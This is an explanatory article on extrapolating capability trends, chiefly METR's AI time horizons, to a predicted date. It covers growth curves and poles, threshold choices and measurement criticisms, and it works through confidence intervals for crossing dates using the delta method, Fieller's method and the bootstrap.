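# Extrapolating several trends to one predicted date: methods and statistical uncertainty

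## How a trend becomes a date

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it beyond the last one. Forecasters usually use the curve to estimate the quantity's value in some future year. To predict when an event will happen, they instead start with a value and find the date when the curve reaches it. People have used this method to predict dates for events with no precedent, such as the full automation of coding (AI systems writing all software without human help) or a technological singularity, a term with several meanings, most of which involve machine intelligence overtaking human intelligence and then growing very fast.

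METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete had doubled every six to seven months over several years. Extending this single trend forward gives tasks of 167 working hours, about a month of one person's work, in 2030. A forecast based on several trends extrapolates each one in this way and then combines the results.

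### The steps

1. Define the event, precisely enough that two people looking at the same evidence would agree on whether it has happened.
2. Choose the indicators, which are quantities that someone has measured repeatedly over time and that the forecaster takes as signs of progress towards the event.
3. Fit a curve to each indicator. The forecaster picks a functional form (a straight line, an exponential and so on) and a data window, then looks for the parameter values that bring the curve closest to the data, usually by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.
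4. Convert each curve to a date, by solving its equation for the time at which it reaches a chosen value or goes to infinity.
5. Merge the dates into one pooled date, for instance by taking their mean or median.
6. State the uncertainty, which ought to cover every choice made on the way and in practice often covers only the scatter of the points around the curves.

Once the forecaster has picked a functional form and a window, fitting the trend and converting it to a date are arithmetic. Everything else, including those two choices, is judgement. Changing the functional form alone can move the date from two years away to two centuries away, as the example below shows.

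### Threshold and pole

The forecaster usually chooses a threshold, the value of the indicator that represents the event, and calculates the crossing date, when the fitted curve reaches that value. This works with any rising curve that reaches the threshold.

Some curves also have a pole, a finite date at which the formula goes to infinity. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) calls it a "weak singularity" when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, which is a threshold, and a "strong singularity" when machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite time, which is a pole. A pole is attractive because it avoids arguments about which value counts, since the curve passes every such value on its way to infinity.

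Kendiukhov's example gives a date of each kind. It uses processor performance as the indicator and assumes that it doubles every 18 months and that the human brain is 100 times ahead. Exponential growth closes the gap in about 10 years. From then on AI designs AI, growth becomes proportional to the square of the current level, and the pole follows 2.16 years later, about 12 years from the start. The factor of 100 is a very rough guess (published estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by many orders of magnitude), but a tenfold error in it moves both dates by only about five years.

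No real quantity becomes infinite, and Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone who works with such models expects one to. A hyperbola can describe a process well for a while, as an exponential can describe the early part of an S-curve, until some limit that was negligible at first dominates. The pole date is therefore best read as the date by which the indicator must have left the curve. A forecaster who equates the pole with an event, or infers from it what the world will look like on that day, has added an assumption.

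### The growth curves

A growth law gives how fast an indicator x grows, dx/dt, as a function of its current level. Ord starts from the family economists commonly use, dx/dt = kx^r, where k is a constant. Growth is linear at r = 0 and exponential at r = 1, and for any r above 1 the curve has a pole.

The table adds two curves from outside that family, the logistic and the double exponential. To make the rows comparable, the indicator in every row stands at 10 today and is growing at a rate of 5 a year, and the threshold is 1,000. In the formulas, t is the time from today, x₀ is today's value, L is a ceiling, t_m is when the logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling, t_s is the pole, and A and α are constants that set the height and steepness of the approach to the pole.

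| Curve | Growth law | Formula | Years to reach 1,000 | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dx/dt = k | x = x₀ + kt | 198 | none |
| Logistic (L = 2,000) | dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L) | x = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t_m))) | 10.5 | none |
| Exponential | dx/dt = kx | x = x₀e^(kt) | 9.2 | none |
| Double exponential | dx/dt = kx ln x | x = x₀^(e^(kt)) | 5.1 | none |
| Power law (α = 2) | dx/dt = kx^(1 + 1/α) | x = A/(t_s − t)^α | 3.6 | in 4 years |
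| Hyperbolic (power law with α = 1) | dx/dt = kx² | x = A/(t_s − t) | 1.98 | in 2 years |

In the exponential row, a growth rate of 5 at a level of 10 makes k = 0.5, and solving x₀e^(kt) = 1,000 for t gives ln(1,000/10)/0.5 = 9.2 years. For the hyperbola, 5 = k × 10² makes k = 0.05. Rearranging the growth law to dx/x² = k dt and integrating both sides gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt. As x grows without limit, 1/x approaches zero, so the pole lies at t = 1/(kx₀) = 2 years. The trend reaches 1,000 about a week before the pole.

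The height of a threshold affects the predicted date much more for some curves than for others. Raising it from 1,000 to 1,000,000 moves the exponential date from year 9.2 to year 23, but moves the hyperbolic date by about a week.

The logistic curve gives a crossing date only if its ceiling, L, is above the threshold of 1,000. The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data because the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation's running record of its measurements, gives this as one reason for not fitting such a curve, since small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

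The double exponential's growth law contains the logarithm of x, so the predicted date depends on the unit used for x. Expressing the same indicator in units a tenth as large, so that it has to go from 100 to 10,000, moves the crossing date from 5.1 to 6.4 years. A careful forecaster adds a scale constant inside the logarithm and fits it along with the other parameters.

### Faster than exponential, without a pole

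Growth faster than an exponential does not always lead to a pole, although it does within the family dx/dt = kx^r. Ord gives the general test. If dx/dt = f(x), then climbing a small step dx takes a time of dx/f(x), so the time needed to climb from x₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) over that range. A pole exists only if this integral is finite and f stays positive throughout. For f(x) = x² the integral is finite. For f(x) = x ln x it grows like ln(ln x), which has no limit, so the curve outgrows every exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time.

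The gap between x ln x and functions that do produce a pole is narrow, so as calculus alone this would be a curiosity. Ord's larger point concerns feedback that works in steps. When one generation of AI systems helps to build the next, progress comes in rounds, and each round takes time. If the rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no pole, however large the gains per round. Even the law with x², which gives a hyperbola in continuous time, then gives a double exponential. To get a pole, the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on chips whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months, and so on, for a total of four years.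 If each round must take at least one month, the pole disappears.

A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that the curve has a pole, as is often inferred. Doubling times also shrink towards zero along a double exponential, which has no pole. This comparison of models does not establish which curve a given set of measurements follows.

The shape of a trend also depends on the scale of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their strength has grown roughly exponentially. Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line and a double exponential into an exponential. If a curve has a pole, meaning that it goes to infinity at a finite date, its logarithm has a pole at the same date.

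### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the indicator behind many recent forecasts of automated coding. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI system works on them. The AI system usually works several times faster than a person.

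METR first pays professionals to attempt software tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the current collection has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each, and that 29% of the tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

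Next comes a logistic curve, which here relates success to task length for a single model and has nothing to do with logistic growth over time. With p for the probability of success and T for the human time, the equation is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ T

and the fit finds a and b for each model. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ T = a/b and the horizon is 2^(a/b). At p = 80% the left side is ln 4, about 1.39. A model with a = 3.54 and b = 0.6, to take invented values, has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12.

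Each model thus contributes one number, which METR plots against the model's release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use the release dates to calculate these numbers, so the exponential rise on the plot is a finding rather than a product of the method. However, they question task length as a measure of difficulty. In their reanalysis, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

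*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists landmark time horizons: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), with an error bar from 5 to 66 hours for the last. The series is not quite uniform, because METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January. Most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, but anyone fitting a curve should take all points from one version of the task set.

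When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon results on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, presented new evaluations on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new plot includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continues on tasks where a program can check the result, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. New date estimates should start from the November values, because the older tasks cannot distinguish between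 the strongest models.

Even then, the indicator covers only one kind of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that time horizons on real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

### Three kinds of interval

A forecaster's range around a trend may be any of three kinds, which differ in width or meaning. Four of Lee's values, for GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, illustrate the differences. A least-squares line through their logarithms has a doubling time of 4.8 months and reaches 167 hours in November 2027. (METR's date of 2030 is based on a longer series with a slower trend.) The points scatter around the line with a standard deviation s of 0.69 doublings.

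A confidence interval for the trend line covers uncertainty about where the line runs, but not the scatter of individual points around it. The line's standard error at a given date is s√(1/n + d²/S), where n is the number of points, d is the distance from their average date, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. Because of the d² term, the interval widens as the forecast moves away from the data. With four points, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of the usual 2, and in November 2027 the interval runs from 9 to about 3,100 hours.

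A prediction interval gives a range for a single new model, which will deviate from the trend line as earlier models did. The formula adds a 1 under the square root, becoming s√(1 + 1/n + d²/S), and the range widens to between 5 and 5,900 hours. More data can shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing, but the prediction interval never becomes narrower than the scatter. The confidence interval is the one needed to estimate when the trend will pass a threshold. An estimate of when a model will first score above the threshold must also account for the scatter, since one unusually good model can cross it years before the trend line does.

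In both intervals, the 95% describes the procedure. If the straight line is the right model, intervals computed this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The 95% is not the probability that the true value lies in a given range. Stating that probability requires a Bayesian credible interval, which combines the data with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the forecaster believed beforehand. With the standard uninformative prior for a straight line, the credible interval for the trend has the same endpoints, 9 and 3,100 hours, but a different meaning. A forecaster who was already fairly sure that the doubling time lies between four and eight months would get a narrower interval, and should tell readers the grounds for that belief.

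## Choosing the event, the threshold and the indicators

A statistical interval around a trend is conditional on the indicator and the threshold. The forecaster chooses both before fitting the trend, and a different but defensible choice can move the predicted date by a year or more.

### Turning an event into a threshold

If an indicator follows an exponential trend, stands at x₀ today and doubles every D months, it reaches a threshold X in D × log₂(X/x₀) months. Doubling the threshold therefore delays the predicted date by D months, however high the threshold already is.

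If a time horizon starts at 16 hours, the longest that METR considered reliable on its older tasks, and doubles every four months, it reaches one work-month (167 hours, or 10.4 times as long) after 3.4 doublings, or about 13.5 months. It reaches one work-year (2,000 hours, or 125 times as long) after 7 doublings, or about 28 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays newer figures from The Information, according to which models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now manage tasks that take a person about a work-week, and the doubling time is 3.6 months. With these figures and a starting point of 40 hours, the work-month is 7.4 months away and the work-year is 20 months away.

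The data give no reason to prefer a threshold of one month to one of a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses one work-month, and predicts only that AI systems that reach it will be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Full automation of coding is a stronger event, and the forecaster has to argue separately for the horizon it requires. Very long horizons are also hard to interpret, because most month-long work involves other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person. METR's data therefore don't show whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone.

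The threshold must also specify a success rate, a kind of work and a kind of worker. Some jobs are worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more, but METR cannot measure a 99% horizon because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. The kind of worker matters because METR times people who are new to the project. When METR gave contractors some repairs to its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it.

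The table converts such choices into months, using METR's published factors and a doubling time of four months. The conversion assumes the doubling time stays the same after the change. METR found this to be roughly true for the 80% horizon (204 days versus 207), and found similar exponential trends in other domains.

| Change to the threshold | Factor | Doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-year instead of a work-month | 12 | 3.6 | 14 months |
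| 80% success instead of 50% | 4–6 | 2.0–2.6 | 8–10 months |
| Hours of staff who know the code instead of contractors' hours | 5–18 | 2.3–4.2 | 9–17 months |
| Operating a computer by sight instead of writing software | 40–100 | 5.3–6.6 | 21–27 months |

### Errors in level and errors in slope

An error in level multiplies every value by the same factor. If all horizons are 20% lower than measured, the doubling time does not change, and the predicted date is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 doublings, or 1.3 months, later for any threshold. The effect of an error in slope grows with the distance to the threshold. A doubling time of 4.8 months instead of 4 delays the predicted date by 2.7 months for the work-month threshold and 5.6 months for the work-year threshold.

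This is why METR cares more about the slope than about any one model's horizon. The original paper argues that its forecast of AI systems doing days or weeks of software work within a decade would hold even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. An error of that size is 3.3 doublings, which shifts the predicted date by 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 23 months if it doubles every seven. That shift hardly matters for a forecast about the next decade, but it is too large for one that names a specific year.

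In practice, errors rarely change every horizon by the same proportion. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a term that penalised steep success curves and so made every curve too flat. According to METR (2026), the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Suppose the latest horizon falls from 16 hours to 12.8 while the horizon from two years earlier does not change. The trend then covers 5.7 doublings in those two years instead of 6, and the doubling time rises from 4 months to 4.2. The predicted date for a horizon of one work-month moves 2.1 months later, compared with 1.3 months if every horizon had fallen by 20%.

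### What kinds of quantity can be extrapolated

A percentage score has a ceiling, so its growth must slow down, and the predicted date depends heavily on how the forecaster models that slowdown. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI completed 23% of such tasks without human intervention in March 2026 and 46% in October. A straight line through the two points reaches 100% in early 2028. An exponential curve reaches 100% in June 2027 and then rises to impossible values. A logistic curve with its ceiling at 100% reaches 90% in early 2028 and 99% in mid-2029, but never reaches 100%. The true ceiling may also be lower, since a test in which 2% of the questions are faulty has a ceiling of 98%.

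Time horizons avoid the built-in ceiling by converting success rates into a task length, which has no upper limit. Another way is to merge many benchmarks into one open-ended score, as the research organisation Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index has no natural unit, which makes a threshold hard to justify. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Today's highest index score therefore does not correspond to an employee's work, if any score does.

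METR has also proposed an indicator measured in dollars, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which an AI system and a human expert achieve the same improvement; at smaller budgets, the AI system is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, a figure that METR calls very uncertain. The six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the apparent gains of two of them turned out to be noise. The budget of a real project provides a natural threshold for this indicator, but a forecaster cannot fit an exponential curve to values of zero.

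Counts of papers or model releases have no upper limit either, but they measure activity. Documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September 2026, which the company attributes to hiring and to staff moving over from other work. Cumulative counts are worse because they keep rising even when the number of new items shrinks every year, so a forecaster should use new items per year.

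Prices approach zero without reaching it, so the threshold has to be a positive amount, such as what a person charges for the same job. The doubling arithmetic then works with halving times, provided that the product's quality stays fixed. Spending differs from price, and extrapolating it can soon give implausible figures. TechRadar reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring it to about $675,000 a day.

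### Which models are on the chart

METR's trend describes the frontier. Of the 14 models METR re-measured in January 2026, 11 were state of the art when they came out. A frontier trend suits an event that happens as soon as one system is good enough. But a record is the highest of several noisy measurements, so it tends to be too high. If five equally capable models are each measured with an independent error of half a doubling (one standard deviation), the highest measurement will be 0.58 doublings too high on average, or 2.3 months at four months per doubling.

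This error shifts only the level of the trend as long as the number of contenders stays constant. If that number grows from one serious model a year to five, the records rise faster than the technology improves. The effect is smaller for time horizons than in the example, because models share much of their error. An easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon without changing which one is highest.

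Gaps in the record matter too. METR does not measure every release, and after the May 2026 update its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as missing. Companies also keep some models unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this result depends partly on unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that scores jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at the same pace as before.

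Outsiders can hardly check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Unreleased models also have no release date. If a forecaster plots them at the end of training but plots older models at their public release, the latest part of the trend will be too steep.

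### Ceilings and revisions

An indicator with no upper limit can still hit a measurement ceiling if the test has no tasks that are hard enough. None of the tasks in METR's January 2026 set takes longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) described that set as nearly saturated within weeks. A ceiling on a percentage scale makes progress look slower than it is. For time horizons, the error can go in either direction, because there are too few failures on long tasks to estimate precisely where the success curve falls to 50%.

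When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. This happened because a few failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Dropping the publicly available tasks cuts the figure for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems that it solved and its predecessor mostly did not. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

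Extending the task set restores some precision but changes the quantity being measured. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Going from 16 hours to a work-month takes 3.4 doublings, so the shorter doubling time alone brings the predicted date forward by nearly four months, without any new model. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not re-measured the three oldest models, which anchor that trend.

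### Criticism of the time horizon

In METR's own notes, a researcher who helped lead the original study tells readers to take the error bars literally. On the old task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. The researcher has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. On the new task set, the interval is 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

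These intervals come from resampling the tasks and the AI systems' attempts, so they leave out any error in the human time assigned to each task. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Only 5 of the 31 tasks labelled as eight hours or longer have human timings. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, and the best models' horizons are probably overestimated. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, though it cannot rule out anything from zero to 60%.

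*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* shows how unreliable an estimate of task length can be. HCAST is the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute. Nobody hired to time the contributor's task finished it, so its listed length is based mainly on hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the number was higher. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Yet when the contributor removed all estimated tasks and repeated the analysis, the predicted date for month-long tasks barely changed.

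A second check, using only tasks that had never been public, first gave a date of 2039. METR replied that the filter had also removed the shortest tasks, the only ones that models before GPT-4 could do, and that this left two years of data instead of six and made the error bars about seven times as wide. With the short tasks restored, the date returned to mid-2030.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes the broadest criticism. METR recruited its testers largely through its staff's professional contacts, used about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most testers could not expect to win. Many tasks or their solutions were public. Witkin argues that such faults could distort the slope of the trend as well as its level, because experts might be only slightly faster than METR's testers on short tasks but much faster on long ones. The true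 horizons would then have grown more slowly than the chart shows.

The most direct test so far supports METR on most of this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The intervals around horizons widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Stronger testers may have taken the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested for lack of data. This bias is close to Witkin's objection, since in both cases the error depends on task length.

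Such an error could be large. Suppose experts need the full labelled time for a 4-minute task but only a fifth of it for a 16-hour task. Then 2.3 of the 7.9 doublings on the chart between those two lengths are an artefact, and a doubling time of four months becomes 5.7 months. Measured in experts' hours, the current horizon is 3.2 hours and the work-month is 32 months away instead of 13.5. METR answers that its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that varies with length has little effect on the slope. If the same fivefold error is spread over that whole range, it lengthens the doubling time by only a fifth. This argument is therefore much stronger for the trend since 2019 than for the faster recent trend, which most short forecasts use.

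Test tasks would still differ from ordinary work even if task times were exact. METR's original study scored its tasks for messiness, such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier half, where none passed 30% success, but they improved at a similar rate on both halves. OpenAI's figures suggest that the gap in performance between test tasks and ordinary work is still wide. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. This puts their 50% horizon at roughly two hours, compared with about a work-week on METR's tasks. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI counts only work finished without human intervention and its task times are presumably for staff who know the code. Taken at face value, the twentyfold gap corresponds to 17 months of progress at four months per doubling.

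If horizons on real work also grow more slowly, as Naam argues, the slope is wrong as well. His comparison, at 80% success, covers only four months. That is about one doubling time on METR's chart, which is too short to establish a separate trend for real work.

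## Fitting one trend and putting an interval on its crossing date

Inverse prediction uses a fitted line to estimate a date from a value instead of a value from a date. The central date takes one line of algebra, but the interval around it is harder to get right because the formula for the date divides by the fitted slope.

### From a fitted line to a date

For an exponential trend in an indicator x, the line to fit is

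log₂ x = a + bt

Here t is time in years, and b is the number of doublings a year. Writing y for log₂ x, and t̄ and ȳ for the averages, least squares gives

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ)/S and a = ȳ − bt̄, where S = Σ(t − t̄)²

Setting the line equal to the logarithm of the threshold X and solving for t gives the crossing date:

t* = (log₂ X − a)/b

The table applies this to six time horizons that METR published in January 2026, with t counted from the release of GPT-4. The last column shows each point's distance above or below the fitted line, in doublings.

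| Model | Release | t (years) | Horizon in minutes (METR's 95% interval) | y | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 1.807 | +0.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 1.952 | 60 (32–106) | 5.907 | −0.47 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.092 | 121 (74–201) | 6.919 | +0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 2.190 | 101 (58–170) | 6.658 | −0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 2.401 | 214 (117–480) | 7.741 | +0.29 |
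| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 2.700 | 320 (170–729) | 8.322 | +0.16 |

The averages are t̄ = 1.889 (1 February 2025) and ȳ = 6.226. S is 4.623, and the sum in the numerator of b is 11.072, so b = 11.072/4.623 = 2.395 doublings a year, or one every five months. The intercept a is 1.702, and R² is 0.98.

The threshold of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, and log₂ 10,020 = 13.291. The fitted line reaches this value at t* = (13.291 − 1.702)/2.395 = 4.839 years, which is 14 January 2028.

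This date illustrates the method on a convenient subset of the data and is not a current forecast. The subset stops in November 2025, leaves out a second version of GPT-4, and uses values from before METR's March 2026 correction. METR's fit to its January data from 2023 onward gave a doubling time of 131 days, compared with 153 here. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours in February 2026, is already above the trend line.

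### Why the range is lopsided

We can estimate the uncertainty in the slope from the residuals, whose squares add up to 0.466. Dividing by n − 2 = 4 (six points less two fitted parameters) and taking the square root gives a scatter s of 0.341 doublings. The standard error of the slope is s/√S = 0.159. With four degrees of freedom, the multiplier q for a 95% interval is 2.776, so the interval for the slope is 1.95 to 2.84 doublings a year.

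That symmetric interval for the slope gives an asymmetric interval for the crossing date. On 1 February 2025, the average date of the data, the fitted line is 7.06 doublings below the threshold. At the fitted slope, it reaches the threshold 2.95 years later. At the steep end of the interval it takes 2.49 years, about five and a half months less, and at the shallow end it takes 3.62 years, eight months more. The wait grows without limit as the slope approaches zero.

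### The delta method

The quickest interval ignores the lopsidedness. The delta method replaces a curved relationship by its tangent at the estimate and works out how far small errors in the inputs move the result. Written around the average date, the crossing date is

t* = t̄ + (log₂ X − ȳ)/b

Let d be the distance from the average date to the crossing date, t* − t̄, here 2.95 years. Differentiating shows that a small error in ȳ moves the date by 1/b times that error, and a small error in b moves it by d/b times that error. In least squares these two errors are uncorrelated, with variances s²/n and s²/S, so their contributions add:

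standard error of t* ≈ (s/b)√(1/n + d²/S)

The standard error of the crossing date is the standard error of the trend line at that date, divided by the slope. With a slope of b doublings per year, a vertical uncertainty of one doubling corresponds to an uncertainty of 1/b years in the date.

In the example, the standard error is 0.1426 × √(0.167 + 1.882) = 0.204 years, or 75 days. Multiplying it by 2.776 gives a margin of 207 days, so the interval around 14 January 2028 runs from June 2027 to August 2028. Nearly all the variance comes from the slope term, 1.882, which grows with the square of the distance to the threshold.

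### Fieller's interval

Edgar Fieller, a British statistician, solved the problem without the tangent. His method tests every candidate date in turn. A date t stays in the interval if the confidence band of the line at t contains the threshold, which means that

(log₂ X − a − bt)² ≤ q²s²(1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

On a chart, this amounts to drawing a horizontal line at the threshold and keeping the stretch that lies inside the band. The inequality is quadratic in t, and its solutions are

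t = t̄ + [d ± (qs/b)√((1 − g)/n + d²/S)]/(1 − g), with g = q²s²/(b²S)

The quantity g is the square of the ratio of the slope's margin of error to the slope. In the example it is (0.441/2.395)² = 0.034, and the limits are t̄ + (2.950 ± 0.566)/0.966. The interval runs from 22 July 2027 to 22 September 2028, or from 176 days before the central date to 252 days after it. If the points scatter independently and normally around a true straight line, with equal variance, this interval has exactly 95% coverage.

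When g is small, the formula reduces to the delta method. As g approaches 1, the late limit goes to infinity. The next table uses the same fitted line as the example, with all six residuals multiplied by the same factor.

| Scatter | g | Delta method | Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.03 | June 2027 – August 2028 | July 2027 – September 2028 |
| Doubled | 0.14 | November 2026 – March 2029 | March 2027 – October 2029 |
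| Four times | 0.54 | October 2025 – April 2030 | September 2026 – May 2036 |
| Six times | 1.22 | August 2024 – June 2031 | after May 2026, or before January 1997 |

The last row is correct, although it looks absurd. Once g exceeds 1, the data no longer rule out a flat or falling trend. A line that rises very slowly reaches the threshold centuries from now, and a line that falls slightly crossed it in the past, which is why the interval includes dates before 1997. At 19 times the observed scatter, the interval includes every date. The delta method still gives a finite range, part of which lies before the last data point.

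Fieller's result applies to any ratio of two estimates. *Ratios* (2007), a short guide to confidence limits for ratios, illustrates it with an ellipse of uncertainty around the point whose coordinates are the denominator and numerator, and two rays from the origin that just touch the ellipse. The limits become unbounded when the ellipse reaches the axis where the denominator is zero. Practitioners often avoid the method because its results look strange, but *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any method that cannot produce unbounded limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount.

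The choice of method makes little difference for a trend this steep and regular. The slope is 15 standard errors from zero, and the two intervals differ by about a month at the early end and six weeks at the late end. The choice does matter for short or noisy series, so a forecaster should compute g before choosing a method.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formulas with repetition. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it, with replacement:

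1. Draw six models at random from the six, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
2. Fit the line and solve for the crossing date.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the dates as the 95% interval.

If one round draws o3 twice and leaves out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the slope rises to 2.41 and the date moves to 23 December 2027. Each round divides by its own slope, so the collected dates are skewed without any special treatment. A round whose slope is zero or negative has no future crossing date. A forecaster must count it as "never" rather than discard it, and if more than 2.5% of rounds are "never", the upper limit is infinite.

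The method works poorly with only six points. GPT-4 is missing from a third of the draws ((5/6)⁶ = 0.33), and those fits rest on nine months of data. A common alternative keeps all six dates and reshuffles the residuals, but its interval is too narrow, at about four months either side compared with seven for the delta method. This is partly because the line was fitted to these same points, which makes the residuals smaller than the true errors, and partly because the percentiles correspond to a multiplier of about 2 instead of 2.776. These differences vanish with large samples. In simulations with 500 subjects, *Ratios* found that Fieller's method, the delta method and two versions of the bootstrap gave practically identical results.

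Running more bootstrap rounds doesn't help either. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, separates the variation due to the original sample from the variation due to resampling. Ten thousand rounds remove nearly all the resampling variation but don't reduce the variation due to the original sample.

The interval also depends on what the forecaster resamples. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, dates the crossing of 167 hours by resampling models 10,000 times and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles. It states that these bands do not cover uncertainty about METR's tasks. To include that uncertainty, a forecaster has to resample the tasks and recompute every horizon before fitting the line. METR resamples at three levels, drawing families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.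 METR says reproducing its results takes about 300,000 logistic fits.

### What the six-point interval leaves out

Fieller's interval is exact under its assumptions. Time horizons violate all of them to some degree.

**Errors shared between models.** All six models attempted the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for AI systems, every measured horizon is too long by the same factor. This error does not change the slope, the residuals or R², so the regression cannot reveal it. If the true horizons were all half as long as measured, the crossing date would be five months later, in June 2028.

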